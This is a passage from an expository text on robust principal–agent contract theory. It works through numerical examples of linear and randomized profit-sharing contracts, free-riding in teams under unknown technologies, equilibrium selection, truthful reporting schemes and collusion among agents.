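The principal can now hold the division of pay fixed and improve the schedule for total pay. Suppose a project can be worth 0, 50 or 100, and each of two agents can work at a cost of 3 or rest at no cost. If both work, the project is worth 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. If either rests, it is worth 0. The contract pays the agents a total of 30 if the project is worth 50 and 50 if it is worth 100, split equally between them.

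If both agents work, expected total pay is 45. Each agent's cost divided by its share is 6, so expected total pay is at least 45 − 6 − 6 = 33. The worst distribution for the principal that still pays the agents 33 gives a value of 50 with probability 0.85 and 100 with probability 0.15. The expected value is then 57.5, and the principal keeps 24.5. Dai and Toikka prove that some technologies bring the principal's profit arbitrarily close to 24.5, so this is the contract's exact guarantee.

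The next step is to draw Carroll's supporting line, which touches total pay at the worst-case outcomes and never falls below it. Here the line is 10 plus 40 percent of the value. The principal adopts this line as the new schedule, then drops the constant payment of 10.

| Schedule for total pay | Pay at 0 | Pay at 50 | Pay at 100 | Floor on total pay | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
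| Original contract | 0 | 30 | 50 | 33 | 24.5 |
| Supporting line | 10 | 30 | 50 | 34 | 26 |
| Line without the constant | 0 | 20 | 40 | 24 | 36 |

Adopting the line cannot lower the guarantee. The line never pays less than the original contract, so the floor on total pay cannot fall. Here it rises by 1, because the agents now receive 10 in the one case in ten where their work fails. Along the line, the principal's profit is always 25 less than 1.5 times total pay. The original contract's worst case is also on the line, so the same formula gives its guarantee of 24.5. Since profit along the line rises with total pay, a floor that is at least as high gives a guarantee that is at least as high.

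Dropping the constant cannot lower the guarantee either, because the principal saves the 10 without changing the agents' choices. The constant is never negative, because the line lies on or above total pay at the worst outcome, and limited liability means that pay cannot be below zero.

The resulting linear contract gives each agent 20 percent of the value. It improves on the original contract but is not quite the best for this team, because a total share of about 37 percent would guarantee 36.3.

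Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, give a shorter proof for one agent that also shows where the slope comes from. They write the worst case as a linear program, which minimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The program chooses the outcome distribution and the cost of a hidden action to make profit as low as possible while leaving the agent at least its known payoff. Its shadow price, λ, is the amount by which the guarantee rises when the agent's known payoff rises by one, and the slope of the line is 1/(1 + λ). The same relation holds for the team in the example, where the shadow price is 1.5 and the slope is 0.4.

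A linear contract also aligns the agents with the principal, because total pay and profit always move together. Alignment among the agents prevents one of them from gaining at another's expense, but under the original contract the team could still gain at the principal's expense. For example, both agents would prefer a certain value of 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing, because it pays them a total of 30 instead of an expected 25. The principal would prefer the gamble, which yields an expected profit of 25 instead of 20.

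### When a bonus does just as well

The proof shows that some linear contract is optimal, but other contracts can tie with it. In the example, suppose the principal pays the two agents a total of 40 if the project is worth 100, and nothing otherwise. This bonus guarantees the principal 36 and earns 54 if there are no hidden actions, the same as the 40 percent share. The two contracts differ only when the project is worth 50, where the share pays the agents 20 and the bonus pays nothing. That never happens under the known actions, so the extra pay does not make those actions more attractive and gains the principal nothing.

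The tie disappears if honest work sometimes leads to a partial success. Suppose that when both agents work, the project is worth 100 with probability 0.85, 50 with probability 0.05 and nothing with probability 0.1. The bonus then guarantees 33 and the 40 percent share guarantees 34.5. Paying for partial success now gives the agents more reason to work, so they would switch to hidden actions only if those paid them more.

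Dai and Toikka's general condition for this is again full support, meaning roughly that honest work can lead to any outcome. If it holds, every optimal contract with a positive guarantee is linear. If no contract has a positive guarantee, paying nothing is optimal, which is a linear contract with a share of zero. Full support is plausible when luck plays a large part in results. It is less plausible when the record is so detailed that some entries could appear only if an agent did something unusual, because the principal could then pay nothing for those entries without weakening the guarantee.

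Dai and Toikka report essentially the same results if the agents play the worst equilibrium for the principal instead of the best, as long as they avoid any equilibrium when another would be better for all of them. The only difference is that there may then be no single best contract, only a series of contracts whose guarantees come ever closer to the best one.

### Drawing the shares at random

So far the principal has offered a single contract with certainty. Carroll left open whether the principal could do better by choosing a contract at random, and this possibility casts some doubt on the case for linear contracts. If the best random scheme used complicated contracts, linear contracts would be optimal only because the models did not allow random choice.

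Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that tossing a coin between two linear contracts can beat every fixed contract. In the earlier single-agent example, with its numbers divided by 100, the known action has an expected output of 1 and a cost of 0.25, and the best fixed share of 0.5 guarantees the principal 0.25. The worst case is a free action with an output just over 0.5. We can imagine that an opponent, whom economists call nature, gives the agent this hidden action to hurt the principal.

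Now suppose the principal tosses a coin between shares of 0.5 and 0.45, and shows the agent the result before the agent chooses an action. If the share were certain to be 0.45, nature could tempt the agent with a free action that produces only about 0.44. But nature still needs a free action that produces 0.5 to tempt the agent when the share is 0.5, and that action is also available when the share is 0.45. The agent would always choose it over a free action that produces 0.44, so output is 0.5 at either share. The principal keeps 0.25 or 0.275, which averages 0.2625.

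Kambhampati shows that a coin toss of this kind raises the guarantee whenever the best fixed contract pays a positive share. The agent has to see the result before acting. A risk-neutral agent who did not know the result would respond to the average share, so the principal would do just as well by offering that average for certain.

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues then found the best random scheme for one agent. They prove that the principal can replace every contract in a random scheme with a linear one without changing the probabilities or lowering the guarantee. The proof is harder than for a single contract because any hidden action that nature provides for one contract is also available under the others.

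In the best scheme, the share can take any value from zero to a maximum s*, and the probability that it is at most s is ln(1 − s)/ln(1 − s*). In the example, s* is about 0.62 and the guarantee is about 0.38, about 50% more than the best fixed share guarantees.

The guarantee holds because a small increase in the agent's share raises its payoff by that increase times its current output. Integrating output over shares from zero to s* therefore gives at least the agent's payoff at s*. The agent can always take the known action, so this payoff is at least s* − 0.25, or about 0.37.

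The principal makes higher shares more likely, in proportion to 1/(1 − s), which exactly offsets the smaller fraction 1 − s that the principal keeps. Expected profit then depends only on the sum of output over all the shares, so shifting output from some shares to others does not reduce it. The value of −ln(1 − s*) is about 0.96, and dividing 0.37 by it gives the guarantee of 0.38.

The principal's gain from this scheme can come partly from more productive actions and partly from lower pay, as Kambhampati and colleagues point out. In the example, the agent's average share is about 0.36, but the agent receives more than half of the output in about 28 percent of draws. The gain can be very large when the known action barely covers its cost. With an expected output of 1 and a cost of 0.81, the best fixed share guarantees the principal 0.01 and the best random scheme about 0.047.

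The principal does not have to commit to the draw. Every share in the range earns the same profit against the worst technology, so the principal has no reason to reject the result and draw again. Offering the agent a menu of contracts does not raise the guarantee further.

### Why the timing of the draw matters

All these gains require nature to choose the hidden actions before the share is drawn. Nature may know the probabilities but not which share will be drawn, so it must choose one set of actions for all the shares. If nature could wait for the draw, it would choose the worst actions for the share drawn. The guarantee of a random scheme would then be the average of the guarantees of its shares, which cannot exceed the best of them.

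Kambhampati and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume nature moves first when the uncertainty is about facts such as which agent will be hired or what a production process allows. A random draw just before the principal offers the contract should not change such facts. The argument is weaker if agents start looking for new actions after learning their share, because the share may influence what they find. Kambhampati also cites work in decision theory in which people reasonably believe that a coin toss does not protect them from this kind of uncertainty. For a principal with that belief, the best fixed share remains the best contract.

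*Optimal Robust Contract Design* (Peng and Tang, 2024) extends the random scheme to Dai and Toikka's teams. The principal fixes the proportions between the agents' shares and draws a single random number that scales all the shares together. For the two agents with costs of 3 and an expected output of 90, the formula gives equal shares, with a total drawn between zero and about 47 percent. This scheme guarantees the principal about 47.7, compared with 36.3 for the best fixed shares. The agents' pay is aligned after every draw because each still receives a fixed fraction of the same value.

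For teams, Peng and Tang prove only that the scheme guarantees at least this much. Their calculation uses the equilibrium with the highest potential, but a team may have other equilibria that are better for the principal. To show that no random contract does better, they would have to find a technology that limits the principal's profit in every equilibrium. They conjecture that their scheme is optimal, but without a proof, a nonlinear random contract for a team could still guarantee more.

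### Knowing only the average results

In another version of the problem, the principal knows every available action and its average result, but not how results vary around that average. Linear contracts are optimal here too, for a different reason.

Suppose the result is a number between 0 and 100, and a contract pays one agent 30 if the result reaches 60 and nothing otherwise. The principal cannot rule out that every result will be either 0 or 100. In that case, an effort with an average result of 50 yields 100 half the time, so the agent expects to be paid 15. For any effort, the agent expects 30 percent of the average result, so the bonus leads to the same effort and the same expected cost as a 30 percent share.

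The expected payment under the share depends only on the average, so the share performs equally well under every distribution with the same average. The bonus performs the same as the share under one of these distributions, so it cannot guarantee more. The same argument applies to any contract when it is compared with the straight line joining its payments at 0 and 100.

Zuo gives this short proof and credits Dütting and co-authors with a longer one from 2019. Both deal with a single agent and a single measured result. When the principal measures several results, there is no obvious pair of extreme outcomes to compare. Zuo therefore works out, for each level of effort, the most the contract could pay on average under any distribution with the right averages. Zuo then draws a flat surface that touches this maximum from above, like the supporting line, at the effort where the maximum exceeds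 the agent's cost by the most. The surface defines a contract with a constant and a fixed rate for each measure. This new contract makes the agent choose the same effort, and there is a distribution under which the original contract does no better. The principal can then improve on the new contract with one that has no constant.

The resulting contract is linear in a weaker sense than Dai and Toikka's. It can pay one rate per sale and another per satisfied customer, and the rates need not be proportional to what each is worth to the principal. This removes uncertainty about expected pay, which is the only problem in this version, but it does not stop agents from using unknown actions to raise a well-paid measure at the expense of a more valuable one.

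Zuo finds that any other kind of contract leads a team to exert no effort. This result depends on the agents sharing the principal's uncertainty, whereas Dai and Toikka's agents know the technology. A firm with experienced staff and a head office that doesn't know what they can do is closer to Dai and Toikka's case, while a new team with an untested product may be closer to Zuo's.

### Risk aversion and a principal who also works

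Fixed shares do not remain optimal under every change to the model. For a single risk-averse agent, Kambhampati cites an early version of Carroll's paper, in which the best fixed contract links the agent's utility from pay linearly to the principal's profit. Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of its pay, and the contract sets this equal to a tenth of the principal's profit. If output is 75, the agent receives 25 and the principal keeps 50. If output is 200, each receives 100. The contract still aligns the two parties' interests, but the agent's share rises from a third to a half because a risk-averse agent values each additional unit of pay less.

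A smaller change is needed when the agent will sign only if the contract offers some minimum expected payoff. The supporting line meets this minimum whenever the original contract did, because it never pays less. But if the constant is dropped, the agent might now refuse to sign. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the best contracts in this case pay a share and possibly a fixed amount, like a salary with a commission.

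The principal's own effort may also matter, as when an investor advises a start-up or a franchisor maintains a brand. Selling the whole project to the agent would then leave the principal with no reason to work, even if the agent could afford the price. Like Holmstrom's partners, the principal and the agent each need a stake in the result. Carroll and Bolte (2023) study this case, and Kambhampati and colleagues list it among the extensions in which linear contracts remain robustly optimal.

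## How much sharing can guarantee, and what free-riding costs

How large a principal should make a team's fixed shares, and whether the team is worth paying at all, depend on how much the shares can guarantee. Suppose a team has two agents, and working costs the first 9 and the second 16. If both work, they produce an expected value of 100. Resting costs nothing, but if either agent rests, the team produces nothing. The surplus when both work is 100 − 9 − 16 = 75.

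Suppose first that the two agents are partners who divide the whole value and want the highest guaranteed surplus. As before, they play the equilibrium with the highest surplus, and they may have any number of actions that nobody knew about when the contract was written.

### A floor under the surplus

Let α₁ and α₂ be the partners' shares, which add up to one. The virtual surplus of an action profile is its expected value less each agent's cost divided by that agent's share:

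virtual surplus = E − c₁/α₁ − c₂/α₂.

With shares of 3/7 and 4/7, the virtual surplus when both agents work is 100 − 21 − 28 = 51. Virtual surplus is the potential from the proof that linear contracts are optimal, with the whole value in place of total pay. It therefore rises whenever an agent gains by changing only its own action.

As in that proof, unknown actions cannot lower the highest potential, and the action profile with the highest potential is an equilibrium. So some equilibrium always has a virtual surplus of at least 51. Its true surplus is at least as high, because the virtual surplus subtracts each cost divided by a share of at most one, which is never less than the cost itself.

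The argument shows that a good equilibrium exists but does not rule out bad ones. Even without hidden actions, both agents resting is an equilibrium here, because neither can produce anything alone. The guarantee of 51 depends on the agents not playing that equilibrium.

### Why the partners cannot count on more

Dai and Toikka show that 51 is also the most these shares can guarantee. They find the worst case by lowering the agents' costs one at a time.

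If the first agent gets a free shortcut that replaces its work, it saves 9 and bears only 3/7 of any loss, so it is willing to take the shortcut as long as the value falls by no more than 9 ÷ 3/7 = 21. The value can then drop from 100 to 79. If the second agent also gets a free shortcut, it saves 16 and bears 4/7 of any loss, so it accepts a further fall of up to 28. The value can then drop to 51, and since neither agent has any costs, the surplus would also be 51.

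At these exact values, the agents would be indifferent between working and taking the shortcut. The table shows slightly higher values, so that they strictly prefer the shortcut.

| Value produced | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 rests | Agent 2 takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 works | 100 | 0 | 73 |
| Agent 1 rests | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 takes the shortcut | 80 | 1 | 53 |

Each agent is better off taking the shortcut, whatever the other does. For example, if agent 2 works, agent 1 gets 3/7 of 80, or about 34.3, from the shortcut and nets about 33.9 from working. In the only equilibrium, therefore, both take the shortcut and the surplus is 53. Smaller margins bring the surplus arbitrarily close to 51.

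Free-riding accounts for the gap of 24 between 75 and 51. The first agent's shortcut destroys 21. The first agent bears 9 of this, which it recovers by saving effort, and the second agent bears 12. The second agent's shortcut destroys 28, of which the first agent bears 12. Each agent therefore ends up 12 worse off than if both had worked, because of the other's shortcut.

This loss arises only when agents divide the output and have hidden actions. A single agent who bore the whole cost of 25 and kept the whole value would never take a shortcut that destroyed more value than it saved in costs, so the surplus would stay at 75 or more. If the partners had no shortcuts, both would work under these shares and produce the full surplus of 75. The partners' shares must add up to one because they are paid out of the value produced, whereas a payer who could give rewards at no cost could promise every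 agent the full value.

### The best division

The shares of 3/7 and 4/7 are the best ones for this team. Each agent's term in the virtual surplus is c/α, which falls at a rate of c/α² as the agent's share α rises. With equal shares, this rate is 36 for the first agent and 64 for the second, so the partners gain by moving some share to the second. At 3/7 and 4/7, the rate is 49 for both, and no further move helps.

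In general, c/α² is the same for every agent when the shares are proportional to the square roots of the costs. Here the roots are 3 and 4. Putting these shares into the formula gives

best guaranteed surplus = E − (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

which is 100 − (3 + 4)² = 51. Peng and Tang prove that no other division does better with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products. Multiplying out the square gives each agent's cost once, plus 2√(cᵢcⱼ) for every pair of agents. The costs alone would leave the true surplus, so the pair terms are what free-riding takes. For this team there is one pair, and its term is 2 × √(9 × 16) = 24.

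Equal shares and shares proportional to cost are simpler rules that come close, each guaranteeing 50. They always tie because each multiplies the total cost by the number of agents. They do much worse when costs differ a lot. If the costs were 1 and 49, both would guarantee nothing, whereas shares of 1/8 and 7/8 would guarantee 36.

The square-root rule gives no share to an agent whose part of the work costs nothing. Such an agent has no reason to care about the result, so the guarantee relies on the model's assumption that indifferent agents do what is best for the team. In practice, it seems wise to give such an agent a small share anyway.

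### What a principal can keep

A principal who keeps part of the value has to choose both the total share to pay out and how to divide it. The best way to divide it is the same as for the partners. If the total is s, the guaranteed profit is then

(1 − s) × (100 − 49/s).

This is the formula for a single agent with an expected output of 100 and a cost of 49. The principal can therefore treat the team as one agent whose cost is the square of the summed roots. The best total share is √(49/100) = 0.7, which means 30 percent for the first agent and 40 percent for the second. In general,

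best guaranteed profit = (√E − √c₁ − √c₂ − … − √cₙ)²,

as long as the expression in brackets is positive. Here it gives (10 − 3 − 4)² = 9. In the worst case the value falls to just above 30, and the principal keeps 30 percent of it.

| Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share | Profit if nothing is hidden | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 16% | 75 | 0 |
| 25% | 35% | 40 | 7.3 |
| 30% | 40% | 30 | 9 |
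| 35% | 45% | 20 | 7.7 |

The contract in the first row only just covers the agents' costs. It is the best contract for a principal who is sure the known technology is complete, but it guarantees nothing. A contract for this team must pay out more than 49 percent of the value to guarantee anything.

With a single agent whose cost is 25, the principal could guarantee 25 by offering a share of one half. Splitting the same work between two agents reduces the guarantee to 9, although agents who can make binding agreements with each other may recover some of the difference.

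Agent i's share is √(cᵢ/E), the same share the principal would offer if agent i were the only agent and the expected value were the same. Adding the second agent therefore leaves the first agent's share at 30 percent, and the second agent's 40 percent comes out of the principal's share, which falls from 70 percent to 30. A principal can guarantee a profit only if the agents' shares add up to less than one. Partners need the same condition to guarantee a positive surplus, because both guarantees require √E to exceed the sum of the √cᵢ.

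Drawing the total share at random also helps here. If the hidden actions cannot depend on the draw, Peng and Tang's scheme guarantees about 19.3 for this team, more than twice the 9 from the best fixed shares. The total share varies between zero and about 81 percent. But the scheme needs the same condition as fixed shares for a positive guarantee, so it does not help teams for which fixed shares guarantee nothing.

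If the agents know several productive ways of working, the partners and the principal may prefer different ones. Suppose the two agents can also do a simpler version of the project that costs each of them 4 and produces 64. The partners would still choose their shares for the original version, because it guarantees a surplus of 51, while the simpler one guarantees 64 − (2 + 2)² = 48. The principal would choose shares for the simpler version, because it guarantees a profit of (8 − 4)² = 16, compared with 9 for the original. High costs hurt the principal more because the principal has to pay the agents enough to make work attractive and keeps only the rest.

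### Costs that no known action avoids

So far, each agent could do nothing at no cost. Dai and Toikka also allow the cheapest known action to be costly, for example because everyone on the team has to spend some time on the work. The formulas above still hold as long as they give a positive guarantee, because an action the payer doesn't know about might still cost nothing.

Partners who cannot guarantee a positive surplus may now lose money. Suppose the original project is worth 40 when both agents work, and the cheapest known actions cost 5 and 7 and produce nothing. With shares of 3/7 and 4/7, the virtual surplus is 40 − 21 − 28 = −9. In the worst case, the team produces nothing, the first agent has no costs and the second spends about 5.1, so the guaranteed surplus is about −5.1. That is better than the −12 that every contract guarantees, but partners who can decline to form the team would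 do better to decline.

Agents with an unavoidable cost also need some share of the value. An agent with no stake in the result would take any action with a slightly lower cost than its known ones, even one that ruined the project. The partners would then do no better than the −12.

### How the required value grows with the team

Suppose n agents each have a cost of c. Their true surplus is positive if the expected value exceeds nc, but the guarantee is positive only if the value exceeds n²c, because the square roots of their costs sum to n√c. With equal shares, each agent bears only one nth of any loss in value, so an agent will accept a fall of up to nc to save c. If all n agents do this in turn, the value can fall by n²c.

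A team of five agents who each have a cost of 1 and are known to produce 100 together can guarantee a surplus of 75 out of a true surplus of 95. If it takes ten such agents to produce the same 100, the true surplus is 90 and the guarantee is zero. Although their combined cost is only a tenth of the value produced, each agent would have to get 10 percent of that value, leaving nothing for a principal.

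Larger teams usually produce more. To examine how much more they would need to produce, the next table uses a case in which each agent who works has a cost of 1 and adds 16 to the known value.

| Agents who work | Known value | True surplus | Guaranteed surplus | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 64 | 60 | 48 | 16 |
| 8 | 128 | 120 | 64 | 11.0 |
| 12 | 192 | 180 | 48 | 3.4 |
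| 16 | 256 | 240 | 0 | 0 |

The true surplus grows with every agent added, but the guaranteed surplus is highest with eight agents, and the guaranteed profit is highest with four. A partnership of twelve would therefore guarantee a larger surplus if it gave four of its members no share and did not expect them to work.

Free-riding would limit the team even if the principal knew everything the agents could do. A principal who was sure that the agents could only work or rest, and who could pay only fixed shares, would offer 1/16 of the value to each of eight agents and keep 64. To get the best guarantee, the principal would instead hire four agents at 1/8 each, keeping 32 if the agents can only work or rest, and never less than 16.

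### Which teams are worth forming

Dai and Toikka's general conclusion, stated in their published abstract, is that a positive guarantee exists if and only if the known technology is sufficiently productive. In their draft, they take this to predict that only sufficiently profitable teams are worth forming, even if setting up a team costs nothing. How much this requirement adds to the ordinary free-rider problem depends on how the agents' work combines.

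In the last table, each agent who works adds 16 to the value, regardless of what the others do. A member of an equal partnership of n gets 16/n for working, at an effort cost of 1, so with more than sixteen members nobody works even if there are no hidden actions. The guarantee reaches zero at the same size. For a team like this, uncertainty lowers the guarantee but does not change which partnerships are viable.

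Suppose the same team produces its value only if every member works. A member who shirks then saves a cost of 1 but loses a full share of the value, which is 16 at any team size. If there are no unknown actions, a hundred partners can all work and produce a surplus of 1,500. But the guarantee still depends only on the value and the costs, so it is zero for any team of sixteen or more. Each member worked because the project would fail completely without them, and an unknown shortcut that does part of the job would remove that threat.

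So the warning matters most for large teams that seem to have no free-rider problem because everyone is indispensable, though it does not mean that such teams will fail. In the worst case for a team of a hundred, every member takes a shortcut, and together the shortcuts destroy almost all of the team's value of 1,600. On average, that is a loss of about 16 for each 1 saved in costs. A member who skips a tedious safety check might do that much damage, but it is harder to believe that every member has such an opportunity.

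Holmstrom's two partners, who each add 40 at a cost of 30, fail the test because together they produce only 80 and would need more than (2√30)² = 120. One partner working alone can still guarantee a surplus of 40 − 30 = 10 by keeping everything it produces. In this case the best contract for the team gives the whole output to one member.

### Shares for a principal who knows the technology

If the principal knows the technology, the best shares depend on how the agents' efforts affect one another. In *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026) study agents who can each choose any level of effort. Their efforts together determine the quality of a project, which determines the probability of each outcome. As in Dai and Toikka's model, payments cannot be negative and the agents play the equilibrium that is best for the principal.

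They prove that in the best contract the product of three quantities is the same for every agent who gets paid for a given outcome:

- productivity, the effect of a little more of the agent's effort on quality, adjusted for how quickly extra effort becomes more costly;
- centrality, the total effect on quality of motivating the agent a little more, including any change in how hard the others work in response;
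- the agent's marginal utility of money, which is the value it places on one more unit of pay.

If the product were higher for one agent than for another, the principal could improve quality at no extra cost by moving some pay from the second agent to the first.

In one numerical example with four risk-averse agents, two are twice as productive on their own as the other two, but raise their colleagues' productivity half as much. When these spillovers are weak, the best contract pays the first two about sixteen times as much as the others. When the spillovers are strong, it pays the other two much more.

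In several standard cases, the square-root rule leads to the same contract as the approach behind these results, even though it has no term for spillovers. *Optimizing Contracts in Principal-Agent Team Production* (Zuo, 2024) considers two agents whose output is 3 times the cube root of the product of their efforts, where each unit of effort costs 1. The best fixed shares for a principal who knows this are one third each. Each agent then spends 1/27 on effort, output is 1/3 and the principal keeps 1/9.

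A principal who feared hidden actions would choose the effort levels that maximize √E − √c₁ − √c₂. These are the same efforts as before, and each agent's robust share is √(1/27 ÷ 1/3), again one third. The contract is therefore the same, but this principal can count on only 1/27 from it, rather than a profit of 1/9.

The two approaches also agree in Zuo's example of agents who can replace each other. Output is 1.5 times the sum of the efforts, each raised to the power 2/3. The best contract gives one agent two thirds of the value and the other nothing. The robust calculation gives the same contract, because the guarantee is higher when only one agent works.

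Dasaratha and colleagues solve a broader family of cases, in which a single number measures how easily one agent's effort can replace another's. Suppose one agent's effort has twice the weight of the other's in production. The best contract might pay the first agent four times as much if the efforts are fairly easy to substitute, and twice as much if they are harder to substitute. Pay approaches equality as substitution becomes impossible. In this family, the cost of effort is proportional to the square of effort and the best payments are proportional to effort, so the payments are proportional to the square root of cost, as the robust rule requires.

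A plausible explanation for the agreement is that, when agents can adjust their effort freely, the known technology already contains many ways to do slightly less work for a slightly worse result. The principal has to pay enough to make these unattractive, even if hidden actions are not a concern. In the example with costs of 9 and 16, the known technology contains nothing between full work and complete failure, so a principal who trusts it would offer 9 and 16 percent, while one who does not would offer 30 and 40 percent.

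To apply the robust formula, the principal needs to know the value and costs of the known action profiles. The condition of Dasaratha and colleagues also requires knowing the spillovers, meaning how each agent's effort changes the value of the others' effort. They show that spillover estimates are good enough to improve a contract if spillovers are moderate, or if the team does not split into nearly separate groups. In their example of two separate pairs with strong spillovers within each pair, a small measurement error can lead the principal to move pay to the wrong pair.

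## What changes when the agents can act together

The guarantees of 51 for the two partners and 9 for the principal assume that each agent chooses its action alone. But agents who work together and know the same facts can coordinate. They may settle on one equilibrium when a contract allows several, agree on what to tell the principal, or choose their actions as a group and share the proceeds. Some of this coordination hurts the principal, but much of it helps under a linear contract.

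### Settling on an equilibrium

In the example with costs of 9 and 16, if the principal gives the agents 30 and 40 percent of the value, there is an equilibrium in which both work and another in which both rest, because neither can produce anything alone. Dai and Toikka assume the agents play the equilibrium that is best for the principal, which here is both working. Their alternative assumption rules out any equilibrium that all the agents like less than another. The agents would work under that assumption too, because working nets them 21 and 24 and resting nets them nothing.

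The agents may still both rest if each doubts that the other will work. Agent 1 gains from working only if it thinks the probability that agent 2 will work is above 9/30, or 0.3. For agent 2, the threshold is 16/40, or 0.4. With shares of 9 and 16 percent, which suit a principal who is sure that nothing is hidden, each agent would have to be certain that the other would work. So the larger shares that protect the principal from hidden actions also reduce how confident each agent must be in the other. But no fixed shares can eliminate the equilibrium in which both rest.

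A more cautious payer would want good results in every equilibrium. Camboni and Porcellacchia (2022), in *Monitoring Team Members*, study a firm that knows what its workers can do but cannot count on them to trust one another, perhaps because it has just merged two workforces with different cultures. In their model, each worker's effort is worth more when the others work too. Like Winter (2004), they find that the firm should rank workers and pay each one enough to work even if everyone lower in the ranking shirks.

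For example, suppose a project succeeds with a probability of 90 percent if two identical workers both work, 50 percent if one does and 30 percent if neither does, and working costs each of them 4. If one worker works, a bonus of just over 10 for success is enough to make the other work too, because the second worker's effort raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, which is worth just over 4. If one shirks, the other's effort adds only 20 points, worth about 2, which is less than the cost of working, so both may shirk. The firm can prevent this by promising one worker just over 20, so that this worker works whatever the colleague does. A bonus of just over 10 is then enough for the colleague. The promised bonuses total just over 30 instead of just over 20, and the two identical workers get different pay.

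The firm in Camboni and Porcellacchia's paper also has an imperfect measure of each worker's own effort. Its best contract pays some workers only for their own measured performance, so they need not guess what their colleagues will do, and ranks the rest. When workers can choose how visible their effort is, they compete for better positions in the ranking by making it easier to observe. In the model, this competition eliminates all the extra pay the ranking would have given them.

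Pay for individual performance is not aligned, so Dai and Toikka's theorem gives it no useful guarantee. The two recommendations differ because Camboni and Porcellacchia's firm knows the technology but worries about mistrust among the workers, while Dai and Toikka's principal trusts the agents to coordinate but worries about what they might be able to do. The unequal bonuses in the example address mistrust, and they keep pay aligned because both workers receive them when the project succeeds. A payer with both worries therefore seems to have a reason to prefer unequal shares in a common result, although neither paper proves that such shares are best.

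Relative pay may lead agents to coordinate on shirking. *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012) gives an example with two managers who can each work at a cost of 1 or shirk for free. The contract pays 10 to a manager who succeeds while the other fails. If both work, each has a 10 percent chance of the bonus, so the expected pay of 1 just covers the cost. If both shirk, each still has a 10 percent chance and expects to net 1. A manager who works while the other shirks has a 15 percent chance and expects to net only 0.5. Shirking together is therefore an equilibrium, and both managers prefer it to working together.

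In Glover's example, the outcome depends heavily on which equilibrium one assumes. Headquarters does best in the equilibrium where both managers work, but the managers would not choose it if they avoid any equilibrium that both like less than another. Headquarters would have to double the bonus to make working the safe choice through the bonus alone. Friendly relations may make such problems worse. Ray and Weretka find that a principal who must eliminate unwanted equilibria may prefer a team whose members dislike each other to a team of altruists.

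### Asking the agents what they can do

Dai and Toikka set aside, as a "trivial solution", the equilibrium in which the agents truthfully report the technology to the principal. The principal can produce this equilibrium by asking each agent to report everything the team can do, then offering the best contract for the reported technology if the reports match and paying nobody if they differ. An agent who lies while the others tell the truth loses its pay, so telling the truth is an equilibrium.

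The same rule supports any lie the agents agree on. Suppose two agents have a method, unknown to the principal, that produces 200 if both use it, at a cost of 10 each. If they report this truthfully, the principal promises each of them 10 for a result of 200 and keeps 180. If both report a cost of 40, each receives 40 and nets 30, and the principal keeps only 120. If only one agent told the truth, the reports would not match and that agent would earn nothing. Both agents therefore prefer the equilibrium in which they lie. Dai and Toikka write that a stricter notion of implementation, combined with limited liability, would rule out the trivial solution.

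Economists have designed reporting schemes that break up agreements to shirk or lie. In one scheme that Glover describes for the two managers, headquarters asks each manager to forecast their own result and adds a tiny reward for a correct forecast. With this reward, a manager who has worked does best to forecast success, and one who has shirked does best to forecast failure. If one manager forecasts failure, the other's bonus for succeeding alone doubles from 10 to 20, which gives the other enough reason to work. Since both managers can foresee this, both work, and headquarters never pays the doubled bonus.

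This scheme costs almost nothing, but headquarters needs to know the probabilities to set the rewards, and Dai and Toikka's principal does not know them. It also assumes that the managers cannot make binding promises to each other. Itoh (1991) points out in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* that agents who can make binding agreements about their work would also agree on what to report, so no reporting scheme improves on letting them organize the work themselves. Carroll's result that menus of contracts do not help with a single agent suggests the same conclusion, since agents who choose everything together are in effect one agent.

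### A team that acts as one agent

A coalition with side payments is a group of agents that chooses its actions jointly and divides its pay among its members by enforceable agreement. It maximizes total pay minus total cost, because it can divide any increase so that every member gains. How the contract divides the pay therefore doesn't matter. The coalition acts like a single agent whose cost is the sum of the members' costs, so Carroll's formulas for one agent give the principal's guarantees. The coalition figures that follow are calculated from those formulas and are not published results.

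When the two partners with costs of 9 and 16 act as a coalition, they keep the whole value and bear the whole cost. They can always produce the known surplus of 75, and they would switch to a hidden action only if it gave at least as much. The guaranteed surplus therefore rises from 51 to 75, which eliminates the loss of 24 from free-riding.

A principal who faces this coalition should offer a total share of one half, the same as for a single agent with a cost of 25, and can then count on a profit of 25 instead of 9. The next table shows the results for other total shares when the principal divides them between the agents in the ratio of 3 to 4.

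| Total share for the agents | Guaranteed profit if they act alone | Guaranteed profit if they act as one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 25 |
| 60% | 7.3 | 23.3 |
| 70% | 9 | 19.3 |

Cutting the total share to 50 percent benefits the principal only if the agents cooperate. If they don't, the guarantee falls to 1. Keeping the share at 70 percent guarantees the principal 9 if the agents don't cooperate and 19.3 if they do. So a principal who doesn't know whether they will cooperate has no reason to change the contract.

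A coalition can still lower the principal's profit under a particular technology. Suppose each agent has a free shortcut, and the team produces 66 if both take it and nothing if only one does. With shares of 30 and 40 percent, agents who act alone have an equilibrium in which both work, and the principal keeps 30. A coalition would get 70 − 25 = 45 from working and 0.7 × 66 = 46.2 from the shortcuts, so it takes the shortcuts. The principal then keeps only 19.8, close to the guaranteed minimum of 19.3.

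Dai and Toikka discuss collusion only in their closing remarks. They argue that aligned pay leaves groups of agents little to gain from colluding, because the agents' payoffs are already similar except for their costs. They add that under a linear contract, any collusive scheme that raises the agents' total compensation also raises the principal's payoff. The shortcuts are consistent with this, because they reduce total compensation from 70 to 46.2. But the remark covers only pay, and the shortcuts show that a coalition may still agree to save effort at the principal's expense. A team with a total cost of 25 and a 70 percent share would never give up more than 25/0.7, or about 36, of value to do so.

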